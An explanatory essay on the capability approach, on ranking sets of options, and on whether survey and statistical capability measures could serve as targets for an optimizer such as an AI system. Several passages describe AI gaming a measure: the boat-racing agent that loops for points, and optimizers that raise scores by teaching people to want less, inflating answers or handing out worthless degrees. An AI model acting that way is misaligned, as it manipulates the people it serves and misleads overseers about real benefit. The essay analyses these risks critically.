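# Can human capabilities be measured well enough to be optimized?

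## What is a capability set, and what must a measure of it do to guide an optimizer?

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy for judging how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by their income or how satisfied they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. Researchers have since applied it to poverty, health, education, disability and the design of technology, including artificial intelligence. Much of that work assesses how people are doing. A more demanding use is to make capabilities an optimization target, meaning a quantity that a person, an institution or an AI system chooses its actions to raise. Whether capabilities can serve as a target depends on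 how well they can be measured.

### One bicycle, three owners

Writers on the approach often explain its vocabulary with a bicycle. Suppose that Ana, Boris and Chandra each own the same model. Each has a job offer ten kilometres away and a child who comes home from school at three. A parent who walks to work would be away all day, but one who cycles can do the job and be home by three. Ana learned to ride as a child. Boris has an impairment that prevents him from riding. Chandra rides as well as Ana but lives where women are not allowed to cycle.

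The bicycle is a resource. Holding the job and looking after the child are functionings, things a person actually does or is. The three parents differ in their conversion factors, the conditions that determine how much a person can do with a given resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts these into personal factors such as Boris's impairment, social factors such as the ban on Chandra, and environmental factors such as roads and climate. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) illustrates environmental factors with a bicycle, which greatly widens what its owner can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but may add nothing in a desert.

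A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings that he or she could achieve, and the person realizes only one of them. All three parents can hold the job, and all three can care for the child in the afternoon, but only Ana can do both. A list of separate opportunities would miss this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a poor single parent who could earn enough to feed the family or supervise the children properly, but not both.

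London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write this down formally, building on Sen's notation. A person has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c*, and the conditions *s* of the society around them. A "pattern of use" *f* turns resources into functionings:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *b* is a list of functionings, with one entry for each thing the person does or is. The person can choose among the resource bundles within reach and the available patterns of use, and each combination yields some *b*. The set of all these lists is the person's freedom, *Q*, which corresponds to the capability set. In the example, *x* is the same for everyone, Boris differs from Ana in *c*, and Chandra differs from Ana in *s*.

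Now suppose all three turn down the job and stay at home. They have the same resources and functionings, but Ana had an option the others lacked. The standard example in the literature compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, conclude that a full assessment requires knowing both each person's set of options and the option they chose. The remedies also differ. An adapted tricycle would enlarge Boris's set, Chandra needs a change in the rules, and Ana needs nothing.

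### Why not income or satisfaction?

Sen objects to income as a measure because people need different amounts of it to reach the same functioning. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) compares two poor people. One earns and eats more than the other but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Pregnancy, a cold climate or heavy labour would have a similar effect. Sen also notes that British death rates fell steadily between 1780 and 1820, while measures of working-class wealth barely rose. Over the next twenty years, wealth seems to have grown a little, but death rates stopped falling and rose.

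Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, also reports a 1997 study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used Chilean household survey data to test how well income accounts for shortfalls in health, schooling and child nutrition. Income by itself was not a significant determinant. It still mattered, but its effect was highly non-linear and depended on personal, household and regional characteristics, which is the pattern conversion factors would produce.

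A measure of satisfaction can miss a person's disadvantage, even though it registers what goods do for them. In his 1979 lecture, Sen considers a disabled man who gets less satisfaction than others from each extra unit of income. A rule that maximizes total satisfaction would give him less money than everyone else. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by "primary goods" such as rights, income and opportunities, but under that standard the man would get nothing extra for his disability. A rule that equalizes satisfaction would give him more, unless he was cheerful enough to be as satisfied as everyone else. Anyone who thinks the cheerful man still has a claim to help must base it on something else, and Sen proposes the ability to do certain basic things, such as moving about. Sen acknowledges that this type of criticism relies on intuition, so it does not refute a reader who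 feels that the cheerful man has no claim.

The cheerful man raises the problem of adaptive preferences, which are wishes or judgments that people have lowered to fit the options they are used to. In his 1985 lectures, Sen describes someone poor, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or custom has taught to be content. He argues that this contentment does not make the person's life good. Desires are no more reliable than feelings, because people who expect disappointment stop wanting what they cannot have. Sen objects that comparing the strength of two people's desires gives biased results: "The issue is not impossibility, but distortion." A measure based on feelings or desires would therefore err systematically rather than randomly, overrating the wellbeing of people who have had the longest time to get used to having little.

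Measuring capabilities does not entirely avoid the problem of lowered expectations, because someone has to decide which functionings count. Sen says they are the ones people "have reason to value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records three readings of this phrase: what a person has concluded is valuable, what the person would value after proper reflection or public debate, and what is valuable whether or not the person thinks so. On the first reading, a lifetime of lowered expectations can still affect which functionings are chosen. Capabilities may also not be sharply separate from resources and happiness. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark surveyed how ordinary South Africans think of a good life. He sides with the capability approach on the whole, but found that it overlaps with both resources and happiness more than Sen implies.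 Sen himself counts happiness as part of a good standard of living, and objects only to treating it as the whole.

Nussbaum argues from human dignity that a state owes every citizen a minimum level of each of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment (Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list). She holds that a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Total income or satisfaction cannot show whether a state meets this requirement, because either can rise while someone falls below the minimum in health. However, Ratti and Graves note that it is not clear what the minimum is.

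Both Sen and Nussbaum also prefer capabilities to achieved functionings because they respect people's choices. A government that promotes capabilities lets people decide how to live, instead of deciding for them as it would if it promoted functionings. This argument does not apply to infants or people with advanced dementia, who cannot make that choice, so most writers accept that others should look after their functionings directly.

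### Capabilities as a standard for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers whether an AI system should aim at a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, or values. He suggests that it might be wise to have AI respect people's objective interests or basic rights, as a limit on what it may do, because people sometimes direct machines to harmful or self-destructive ends. He also warns that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, since people can be mistaken. Adaptive preferences are one way this happens. Gabriel ultimately proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than settling on interests.

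London and Heidari explicitly adopt the capability approach, using the model above to define when an AI system meaningfully benefits someone and to distinguish real assistance from paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Ratti and Graves turn the approach into a method for auditing medical AI. The auditor asks which central capabilities a tool affects, then which conversion factors determine whether patients benefit from it.

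None of these authors proposes having a machine maximize the standard. London and Heidari do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical obstacles to doing so. Their model is a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, unlike the formal AI objectives that other researchers have computed from the goals a person could reach. Sen was bolder in one respect in his original lecture, where he noted that an index of basic capabilities could be used the way utilitarians use utility, with each claim judged by how much it would add to the index. But he left open how to construct the index, which he called a serious problem.

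### When a description becomes a target

A measure can describe a situation well and still be a poor thing to maximize. Once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The bicycle example shows how this can happen without any dishonesty.

Suppose a village has 100 adults. Forty own bicycles, and 38 of them cycle to work; nobody else can get there. Ownership is an excellent proxy for mobility, meaning a measurable quantity that can stand in for the one that matters, because people who cannot ride, or are not allowed to, seldom buy a bicycle. An agency then tries to raise ownership by giving a bicycle to each of the other sixty adults. If twenty of them are able and free to ride, ownership rises from 40 to 100 and mobility from 38 to 58. Ownership used to exceed the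 number of mobile adults by two, and now exceeds it by 42. It was informative because people decided for themselves whether a bicycle was worth buying, and the agency bypassed that decision.

The damage depends on how hard the agency optimizes its measure. If it had given only ten bicycles to the first villagers who asked, nearly all might have gone to riders. This is why capable optimizers are a particular worry. Gabriel observes that a broad objective is hard to specify fully, so an AI system will probably optimize a proxy, and that even an almost correct proxy can have a disastrous optimum. In his small-scale example, researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race.

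### Five demands on a target

A capability measure must therefore meet more requirements to guide an optimizer than it would if used only for reporting. It must rank capability sets, be estimable from obtainable data, keep tracking capabilities when someone acts to raise its value, resist manipulation by people who gain from a false reading, and leave out nothing important.

Two capability sets are easy to rank when one contains everything in the other and something more. Sen calls this dominance, and it ranks Ana's set above Boris's. But if Boris wins a place at an evening college that is closed to Ana, dominance no longer ranks the two. A statistician can report both sets without ranking them, but an optimizer that can fund only a cycle path or a college has to choose, and its choice implies a ranking. Fixed weights for each capability won't always work either, because the value of one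 can depend on another. Most opportunities, for example, are worth little to somebody with no food. Some capabilities also depend on what other people choose. Two parents may each be free to take a demanding job provided that the other does not, so a measure that adds up their separate options will count a freedom that they cannot use together.

A capability set is hard to estimate because only one of its elements ever happens. Surveys can record what people own and do, but the rest of the set consists of things they could have done, so functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. Basu and López-Calva doubt that anyone can fully formalize capability, and they recommend comparing societies on a few salient functionings, such as whether people can read or have enough to eat. They don't consider the lack of a full formalization an embarrassment, since utility and liberty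 are also useful without one. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but an optimizer can use only the parts of it that have been formalized.

In the village, the measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Measures of satisfaction can fail in a worse way. If people can learn to be content with little, an optimizer can raise the score by teaching them to be, which may be much easier than improving their lives. A capability survey that asks people whether they can do the things they want to do has the same weakness, because their answers improve when they want less.

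A measure must also withstand false reports from people who know the truth and profit from hiding it. A household may understate what it can do in order to qualify for aid, and an official may overstate what a programme achieved. This temptation goes back to Sir William Petty, whose *Political Arithmetick* of about 1676 began the statistical measurement of living standards. He wanted his figures to show that the King's subjects were not so badly off "as discontented Men would make them". People already have reasons to distort measures that are only descriptive, and attaching money or an automated decision to a measure gives more people a reason to do so.

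A measure should leave out nothing important and use data that can be obtained, but these requirements are hard to reconcile. Petty thought that the condition of the people included their safety and happiness, but he measured almost nothing except wealth, because he could count it. A full account of a society's options would also include capabilities that nobody should want to expand, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a husband's capability to commit domestic violence. Sen describes a conflict between relevance, which requires taking in the complexity of people's lives, and usability, which requires restraint, and he advises economists to face it without making too much of it. This is sound advice for a table of statistics, since a reader can notice what is missing and allow for it. But a capability missing from an optimizer's objective has a weight of zero, so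 the optimizer will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the objective includes.

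## When is one set of options better than another?

An optimizer that can fund a cycle path or a college, but not both, needs a rule for ranking the sets of options each would produce. Economists have proposed several rules and worked out which assumptions lead to them. The rules' differences are easiest to see with very small sets, which economists call menus. Suppose Ana could earn a living in five ways: teaching, nursing, sorting rubbish, breaking stones or begging. Each stands for the whole life that goes with it, and she would choose teaching or nursing over any of the others.

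Under dominance, a choice between teaching and nursing is at least as good as teaching alone, because the larger menu contains the smaller. But dominance does not rank the two good jobs against the three bad ones.

### Counting the options

The simplest rule that ranks every pair of menus is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible assumptions leave no alternative. They wanted to measure freedom for its own sake, apart from its use in getting what one wants. Their assumptions are:

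- Any two menus with one option each offer equal freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, does not change how they rank.

The proof starts with teaching alone and sorting rubbish alone, which offer equal freedom. Adding nursing to each keeps them equal, so teaching and nursing offer as much freedom as sorting rubbish and nursing. Nursing alone also equals breaking stones alone, so adding sorting rubbish to each makes sorting rubbish and nursing equal to sorting rubbish and breaking stones. The two good jobs therefore offer as much freedom as two bad ones. Breaking stones and begging together offer more freedom than breaking stones alone. Adding sorting rubbish to both shows that three bad jobs offer more freedom than two, and therefore more than teaching and nursing. The same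 reasoning works for menus of any size, so only the number of options matters.

Sen objects that if we rank menus by the number of options, adding a bad option counts as a gain. In his example, which Foster (2010) adapts in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, one menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting ranks the two menus equally, and adding one more awful option to the second would rank it higher. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

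Foster traced the problem to the assumption that all single options offer equal freedom. When he weakened the other two assumptions, so that an extra option need not be a strict gain and removing a shared option may change the ranking, the only rules left were counting, counting up to some maximum, and treating all menus as equal. None of these accounts for how good the options are. An optimizer maximizing the count could raise it by offering Ana more kinds of rubbish to sort, or by listing one job under several titles. AI objectives that count the goals a person could reach have the same problem.

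### Valuing a menu by its best option

Economists more often value a menu by its best option, the one the person would choose. If Ana prefers teaching to everything else, adding begging to a menu that includes teaching doesn't make it better, and the three bad jobs rank below teaching alone.

However, this rule gives unchosen options no value, so teaching alone is worth as much as teaching and nursing together. It also treats fasting and starving as equal, because under it a person who would fast anyway loses nothing when someone takes the food away. An optimizer that could predict Ana's choice would close off every other job if doing so saved a little money.

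The rule also assumes that Ana herself chooses. Foster points out that if an enemy chose for her, she should judge each menu by its worst option, and adding options could hurt her but never help her.

Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu tried combining quality and quantity in 1993. One of their rules compares the best options first and uses the count to break ties, but it still treats adding begging to a menu that contains only teaching as an improvement. Another ranks two menus only when quality and quantity agree. Under a stricter test that Sen proposed in 1991, one menu is at least as good as another if each option in the second can be paired with a different option in the first that is at least as good. Foster calculates that, for five options with no ties, requiring quality and quantity to agree leaves about 10% of comparisons undecided, while Sen's test leaves about 15% undecided. These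 percentages are modest, but Foster finds the combinations ad hoc as long as nobody explains why an option that Ana will never take should matter.

### Keeping options open

One explanation is that Ana might turn out to want it. In 1979 the economist David Kreps analysed the preference for flexibility, in which a larger menu has value because people do not yet know their future tastes. Kenneth Arrow later built a measure of freedom on this idea. If Ana has two possible tastes, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the value of a menu *A* is

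*V*(*A*) = *p*₁ × (best value in *A* under taste 1) + *p*₂ × (best value in *A* under taste 2)

Suppose teaching is worth 10 and nursing 6 under the first taste, while teaching is worth 4 and nursing 10 under the second. Sorting rubbish, breaking stones and begging are worth 2, 1 and 0 under both.

| Menu | Number of options | Best option, if Ana is sure to prefer teaching | Flexibility, even odds | Flexibility, 80% odds on preferring teaching |
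|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1 | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Nursing | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Teaching, nursing | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Teaching, sorting rubbish | 2 | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Sorting rubbish, breaking stones, begging | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Flexibility gives the most sensible results. A second good job adds value to a menu, but a bad one doesn't. However, whether teaching alone ranks above nursing alone depends on how likely each of Ana's possible future tastes is, so the optimizer needs those probabilities and a common scale for comparing the tastes. Foster's "effective freedom" ranking needs neither. It places one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every possible taste, and better under at least one. In the table, this leaves nursing alone unranked against the two menus where teaching is the only good job, but settles every other comparison.

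The other rules are extreme cases of Foster's ranking and Arrow's formula. If Ana has only one possible taste, Foster's ranking becomes the best-option rule. If she might have any taste, one menu can outrank another only if it contains all the other's options. Arrow's formula becomes a count of the options if every possible order of preference is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with. Counting therefore suits an optimizer that assigns equal probability to Ana preferring begging to teaching and teaching to begging.

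Sen has emphasized that the value of flexibility also depends on when people learn what they want. In the table, Ana finds out before she chooses. If she had to commit to a training course first, with even odds on which job she would turn out to want, she would pick nursing, and having both jobs available would be worth 8 instead of 10.

Flexibility is a fragile reason for an optimizer to protect options, because the options lose value as the optimizer gets better at predicting what people will want. If it became certain that Ana would prefer teaching, nursing would again be worth nothing. Foster also notes that his measure is the same whether chance, her mother or Ana herself settles her taste. An optimizer could therefore persuade her to want only what is already on offer without reducing her measured freedom at the moment she chose.

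### When people weigh functionings differently

So far, each comparison has involved only one person's menus. A public agency, or an AI system serving many people, also has to judge which of two people is worse off. Dominance seems a safe place to start, since someone with more of every functioning than another person is surely better off. Sen argued that such judgments don't require agreement on how to weight the functionings. His "intersection approach" keeps only the judgments that hold under every reasonable weighting.

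It also seems right to let people weigh their own functionings, so that if Ana considers one life better for her than another, the measure agrees. Economists call this a form of the Pareto principle. Unfortunately, the two ideas conflict. Suppose that health and schooling each have a score out of ten. Ana gives health three times the weight of schooling, and Chandra does the opposite. Writing health first, compare four situations:

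1. Ana is better off with (7, 2) than with (3, 8), because her own weights give 23 against 17.
2. Ana with (3, 8) is better off than Chandra with (2, 7), because she has more of both.
3. Chandra is better off with (2, 7) than with (8, 3), because her own weights also give 23 against 17.
4. Chandra with (8, 3) is better off than Ana with (7, 2), because she has more of both.

These judgments form a cycle that starts and ends at Ana with (7, 2). No set of scores can satisfy all four, so an optimizer has nothing to maximize.

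Brun and Tungodden (2004) examined this problem in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, first circulated as *The indexing impasse* (1998). They concluded that the intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found a similar tension when the differences are between communities. For example, Ana and Chandra might have no unusual tastes but live in places whose norms give health and schooling different weights.

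Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, showed that a single disagreement over one pair of bundles is enough to create a cycle, provided that a small enough change in a functioning never overturns a clear preference. Taking a little from the preferred bundle and adding a little to the other then creates the dominance comparisons that complete the cycle. Giving one functioning absolute priority would block this step, but Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, find absolute priority implausible because the tiniest gain in health would then justify any loss of money.

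The conflict remains when we compare capability sets instead of single bundles, as Fleurbaey (2006) proved in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*. Here, one set dominates another if, for every option in the second, the first offers something with more of every functioning. One possible reason to leave people's priorities out of the measure is that a person with a larger set can choose according to her own. Fleurbaey accepts that a badly composed set is less harmful than a badly composed bundle, because it still leaves some choice. But he asks why people should have no say in which options their sets contain. A town that offers Ana ten kinds of evening class and no clinic has given her plenty of options, mostly of a sort she cares little about.

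### What an optimizer can still decide

Sen usually leaves options unranked when they are hard to compare. A measure need not settle everything, as he says, but incompleteness does not by itself remove the circle, because he would want to make each of the four comparisons in it. One of the two principles has to be dropped. An optimizer that keeps dominance and ignores personal weights can reject any plan that leaves someone with less of everything, but it cannot trade health against schooling. If it instead keeps personal weights and drops dominance between people, it can improve each person's life by that person's own standards, but it cannot determine whom to help first. Tungodden and Vallentyne propose making comparisons between people depend on those people's conceptions of a good life. Their proposal is coherent, but they concede that it leaves a broad range of cases undecided.

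An optimizer also needs a rule for changes that dominance doesn't rank. Suppose it treats them as permitted, and moves Ana from (7, 2) to (2, 7) and then to (6, 1). Dominance rules out neither move, since each raises one functioning and lowers the other, but she ends up with less of both than she started with. To prevent this, the optimizer would have to compare each new plan with her earlier positions as well as her current one, or leave unranked choices to someone else.

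With agreed weights, the optimizer can compare any two bundles. If health and schooling count equally, (3, 8) and (8, 3) score 11 each, and (7, 2) and (2, 7) score 9. The optimizer will then move both women from the bundles scoring 9 to those scoring 11, even though each considers her new bundle worse. Rawls suggested taking the weights from a representative member of the worst-off group. Fleurbaey recounts Richard Arneson's reply that anyone with different priorities could complain of being judged by someone else's idea of a good life. This complaint applies to any index with fixed weights, including those used in development statistics.

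Fleurbaey prefers to respect personal weights and keep dominance only along a single line of reference bundles. Suppose that the line contains bundles with equal health and schooling. Each person's score is the level of health and schooling in the equal bundle that she would find as good as what she has. Ana scores 5.75 with (7, 2), because (5.75, 5.75) also gives her 23 points, and 4.25 with (3, 8). Chandra scores 5.75 with (2, 7) and 4.25 with (8, 3). This method can compare every case and preserves each woman's own ranking. However, it counts Ana with (3, 8) as worse off than Chandra with (2, 7), even though Ana has more of both.

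The choice of line also affects who gets help. If the reference bundles contain twice as much health as schooling, Ana with (7, 2) scores about 3.3 and Chandra with (2, 7) scores 4.6, although they were tied before. Fleurbaey holds that fairness principles should settle the choice, for example by taking an equal share of society's resources as the reference. That is a moral decision that an optimizer cannot derive from data about what people prefer.

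Minimum thresholds, like those Nussbaum defends, require less. With a minimum of 3 in both health and schooling, Ana with (7, 2) and Chandra with (2, 7) each fall short, while (3, 8) and (8, 3) pass. The optimizer's first task is to bring both women up to the minimum, but using these bundles to do so again overrides their own rankings. If it can help only one of them, the threshold does not determine which, because each is one point short, Ana on schooling and Chandra on health. Once everyone has reached the minimum, the threshold gives no reason to prefer one further improvement over another.

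## Can options that nobody takes be observed?

Every rule for ranking capability sets requires knowing what the sets contain. An observer who sees Ana at home with her child can record that functioning, but not the job she could also have held. Burchardt and Le Grand (2002) explain in *Constraint and Opportunity* that behaviour depends on both a person's options and their preferences, so an observer cannot separate the two by watching the behaviour.

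Sen's comparison of fasting with starving shows that one observation of what a person did can't establish what else she could have done. If a woman ate nothing yesterday, her capability set may have contained only hunger, or it may also have included a meal. Knowing what she wanted would sometimes help. If she longed to eat, no meal was within reach, but if she meant to fast, she may or may not have been able to eat. Watching her for longer does not solve the problem, because someone who never wants lunch and someone who can never get it both go without lunch every day. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of the same data cannot show which is right.

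Some economists use statistical models that treat capability as a latent variable, a quantity inferred from several observed indicators. Others ask people what options they have, compare them with similar people, or record the alternatives they turned down.

### Asking people directly

*The Development of Capability Indicators* (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60 survey indicators to cover Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. The polling company YouGov put the questions to 1,048 people in Britain in February 2005. Some questions are directly about freedom, such as whether respondents could take part in political activities that affect them if they wanted to. Others record whether a functioning is missing and why, which helps distinguish fasting from starving. For example, someone who rarely eats fresh meat, chicken or fish counts as inadequately nourished if the reason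 is money, but not if they are vegetarian or dislike the taste. Many of the remaining questions record only functionings or past events, such as how often people use their imagination and whether anyone has assaulted them.

Some of the coding is open to dispute. Only lack of money counts as a constraint on taking a week's holiday, so a single parent who never has a free week is coded as able to take one. A tenant who cannot move because the council is unlikely to rehouse her is also coded as able to move.

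Anand and colleagues then tested which indicators were associated with life satisfaction. Among the 559 respondents with complete answers, the indicators and two measures of work status together accounted for 61% of the variation in satisfaction. After the researchers dropped the weakest indicators, 17 from many areas of life remained statistically significant. This suggests that the questions cover things that matter to people, but it is weaker evidence that they measure options, because a cheerful person may rate both her life and her opportunities generously. When the researchers controlled for personality, only one of the 17 lost significance, which suggests that cheerfulness is not the whole explanation. However, a personality test might not detect that someone has lowered her expectations.

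Health economists use a much shorter questionnaire, ICECAP-A, to judge whether treatments and services are worth their cost. It has one question on each of five attributes: stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement (making progress in life) and enjoyment. Each question offers four statements to choose from, ranging from no capability to full capability. According to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, the wording "I am able to" or "I can have" at the start of the statements is meant to elicit capabilities rather than functionings.

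Researchers turn the answers into a score using weights based on the British public's judgements. They collected these judgements by best–worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst features of a described life. A related questionnaire for older people, ICECAP-O, works the same way. *Purpose in life as a predictor of capability well-being among older adults*, a recent Thai study, gives its weights for full capability as 0.2535 for attachment, 0.2094 for control, 0.1923 for having a role, 0.1788 for security and 0.1660 for enjoyment. These add up to 1, the highest possible score. An optimizer maximizing this score would give up all of a person's capability for enjoyment if doing so took her from no attachment to full attachment. The weights are also a poor fit for other countries. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* applies British weights to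 Chinese parents because no Chinese ones exist, although the Chinese questionnaire replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness".

*Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) examined whether people understand the ICECAP-A questions by having 34 British adults think aloud while they answered. Of the 170 answers, six contained an error, and ten were a struggle but ended in an appropriate answer. On the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, the participants made errors somewhat more often, in 12 of 204 answers, but struggled less. Several clearly grasped the idea of capability. One explained that being independent in only a few things was probably a choice. But another wondered whether "can have" meant being worthy of love, and then reported how much love he actually had. Some participants thought of their future potential rather than their present options.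 Some treated their families as a constraint on their independence, while others saw family life as something they had chosen. People can therefore interpret the questions differently even when few of their answers contain errors.

The answers are also fairly stable. When people completed ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, their answers were moderately consistent, though somewhat less so than their self-reported health (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014, *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*).

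A more direct test is whether people report capabilities that differ from their functionings. In *Do capability and functioning differ?*, Al-Janabi (2017) altered ICECAP-A to ask about both side by side. The 943 respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis, so they do not represent the whole population. Capability exceeded functioning in 12% of the paired answers and equalled it in 86%. In the other 2%, people claimed to do more than they were able to, which is impossible. About a third of respondents reported more capability than functioning in at least one pair of answers.

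The gaps were most common for achievement (17%) and least common for attachment (8%), but the scale may explain this difference. Someone who already reports the highest functioning cannot report a higher capability, even if they have options above the scale's top level. For attachment, 71% of people reported the highest functioning, compared with 35% for achievement. Among people below the top level, roughly 29% reported a gap for attachment and 27% for achievement.

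The reasons for the gaps also matter, but Al-Janabi did not ask for them. People in impaired health were more likely than people in full health to report that they could do more than they did (15% compared with 5% for autonomy). Al-Janabi suggests that some may have been thinking of what they are innately capable of, ignoring their current circumstances. If so, their answers overstate their real opportunities, since illness is one of the conversion factors a capability measure should take into account.

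Adaptation can bias the answers in the same direction. Burchardt and Le Grand recount Nussbaum's objection to surveys that ask whether people lack something because they cannot afford it or because they do not want it. A woman struggling to get by may say she doesn't want a second home because the idea is so unrealistic, and the survey counts her as free to have one. In the think-aloud interviews, a 77-year-old who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with mobility on the health questionnaire. Al-Janabi and colleagues did not find people lowering their standards in this way on ICECAP-A, but few participants were in poor health. Older participants did interpret "achievement" differently.

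A recent Austrian study, *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units*, tested a version of the questionnaire for end-of-life care on 293 palliative care patients. The scores distinguished patients with milder symptoms from those with more severe ones, and correlated moderately (0.35) with a general health measure. But on every attribute except physical and emotional suffering, between 67% and 85% of patients gave the highest answer. This could be because the care was excellent, the questions were undemanding, or the patients had stopped expecting much.

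People who don't know what options they have may overstate or understate them. A person who has never applied for a loan, for example, may not know whether a bank would grant one. This becomes a serious weakness if a system is rewarded for raising people's answers, because it could tell them that they are capable of almost anything. None of these studies tested that situation. People who never try an option may never find out that they were wrong about it, so answers about capabilities are easier to inflate in this way than answers about functionings, which people can check against what they actually do. Under Anand and colleagues' coding, the system could also persuade a poor family that they never liked meat, which would raise the score as much as giving them money to buy some. An auditor could make real offers to a random sample and see whether people were able to take them up, but would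 learn little about those who declined.

Rewards would create another problem when other people answer on someone's behalf. In two recent studies of English care homes, *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life* and *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life*, staff filled in ICECAP-O for residents, although it was not designed for that use. If a home's funding depended on the score, its staff would in effect be rating the care they provide.

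### Comparing similar people

Burchardt and Le Grand wanted to know how many people without paid work had chosen not to have it. They assumed that a person's options include whatever similar people do, and used survey data on about 5,800 British adults of working age, mostly from 1998 and 1999. Those without paid work included students, carers, early retirees and people who were ill, as well as the unemployed.

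The result depends on what "similar" means. If only age and sex lie outside a person's control, then a disabled man's options include every job held by men of his age. Burchardt and Le Grand therefore added constraints in four layers, starting with the ones that people can do least about. With all four layers, the model is:

Probability of having work = Φ(*β*₀ + *β*₁*L*₁ + *β*₂*L*₂ + *β*₃*L*₃ + *β*₄*L*₄)

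Each *L* is a group of characteristics, each *β* stands for the weights estimated from the data, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The method provisionally classes people without a job as out of work by choice if their predicted probability is at least the average for their sex.

| Constraints taken into account | Men without work who appear to choose it | Women without work who appear to choose it |
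|---|---|---|
| Age, ethnicity and parents' social class | 35% | 50% |
| The above, plus health | 25% | 47% |
| The above, plus education and work experience | 20% | 31% |
| The above, plus local unemployment, housing, family and caring duties | 20% | 25% |

The share of women who appear to be choosing falls by half across the rows, even though nobody's options change. Among the men classed as choosing, 43% were disabled in the first row and only 5% in the last.

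The method assumes that anything the listed constraints don't explain is taste, rather than a hidden obstacle or bad luck. It also assumes that the listed characteristics affect employment by changing people's options and not their wishes. Having a child aged two or under lowers a woman's predicted probability of working by about 45 percentage points and a man's by about 7. Some of that difference may come from a lack of childcare and some from what mothers want, but the model treats all of it as constraint.

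Burchardt and Le Grand accept this where circumstances beyond people's control have shaped their wishes, which gives the method an advantage over questionnaires. If members of a minority have learned not to hope for good jobs, their low employment still shows up as a constraint. Ignorance is harder to handle, because someone who never heard about the vacancies that similar people filled will look as though he turned them down.

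As a check, Burchardt and Le Grand started from the opposite assumption, that nobody had chosen to be out of work. They then counted students and people who said they did not want a job as choosing, unless they were disabled, mentally ill or caring for someone full time. Only 8% of the men without work and 13% of the women counted as choosing on both tests. About half of the people the comparison had classed as choosing said they wanted a job. Of the men in this group, 66% had looked for work in the previous four weeks, compared with 26% of the men who wanted work but had a low predicted chance of having it. The comparison had evidently classed people as choosing when hidden obstacles or bad luck kept them out of work, so it is a poor guide to any one person's options.

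Inferring capabilities from functionings is more reliable for large groups, where luck tends to even out. Robeyns reports a common rule of treating a gap in functionings between groups as a gap in capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why their members would choose differently. The rule works well for assault, which nobody chooses, and less well for part-time work.

A system rewarded for raising predicted opportunity could exploit the model. The model predicts that women with no qualifications are 24 percentage points less likely to work than similar women with degrees. Handing out worthless degrees would close this gap in the predictions, because the model's weights were estimated when people had to earn their degrees. Rewarding the system for closing the gap in actual employment would prevent this, but the system could then push parents into jobs they did not want, and the measure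 would count those jobs as new opportunity.

### Recording what people turn down

Sen suggested describing functionings more finely, so that fasting and starving count as different functionings. He calls fasting a refined functioning because its description includes the alternatives the person had. Fleurbaey proposed treating the exercise of choice as a functioning in its own right. Robeyns sees the appeal of these approaches, since they let researchers learn whether people had options while staying with things an observer can record.

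The proposal directs attention to cases where untaken options leave evidence, such as a declined job offer or an unused nursery place. Anand and colleagues' question about meat is a survey version of the same idea. The identification problem remains, because somebody still has to establish what the alternatives were.

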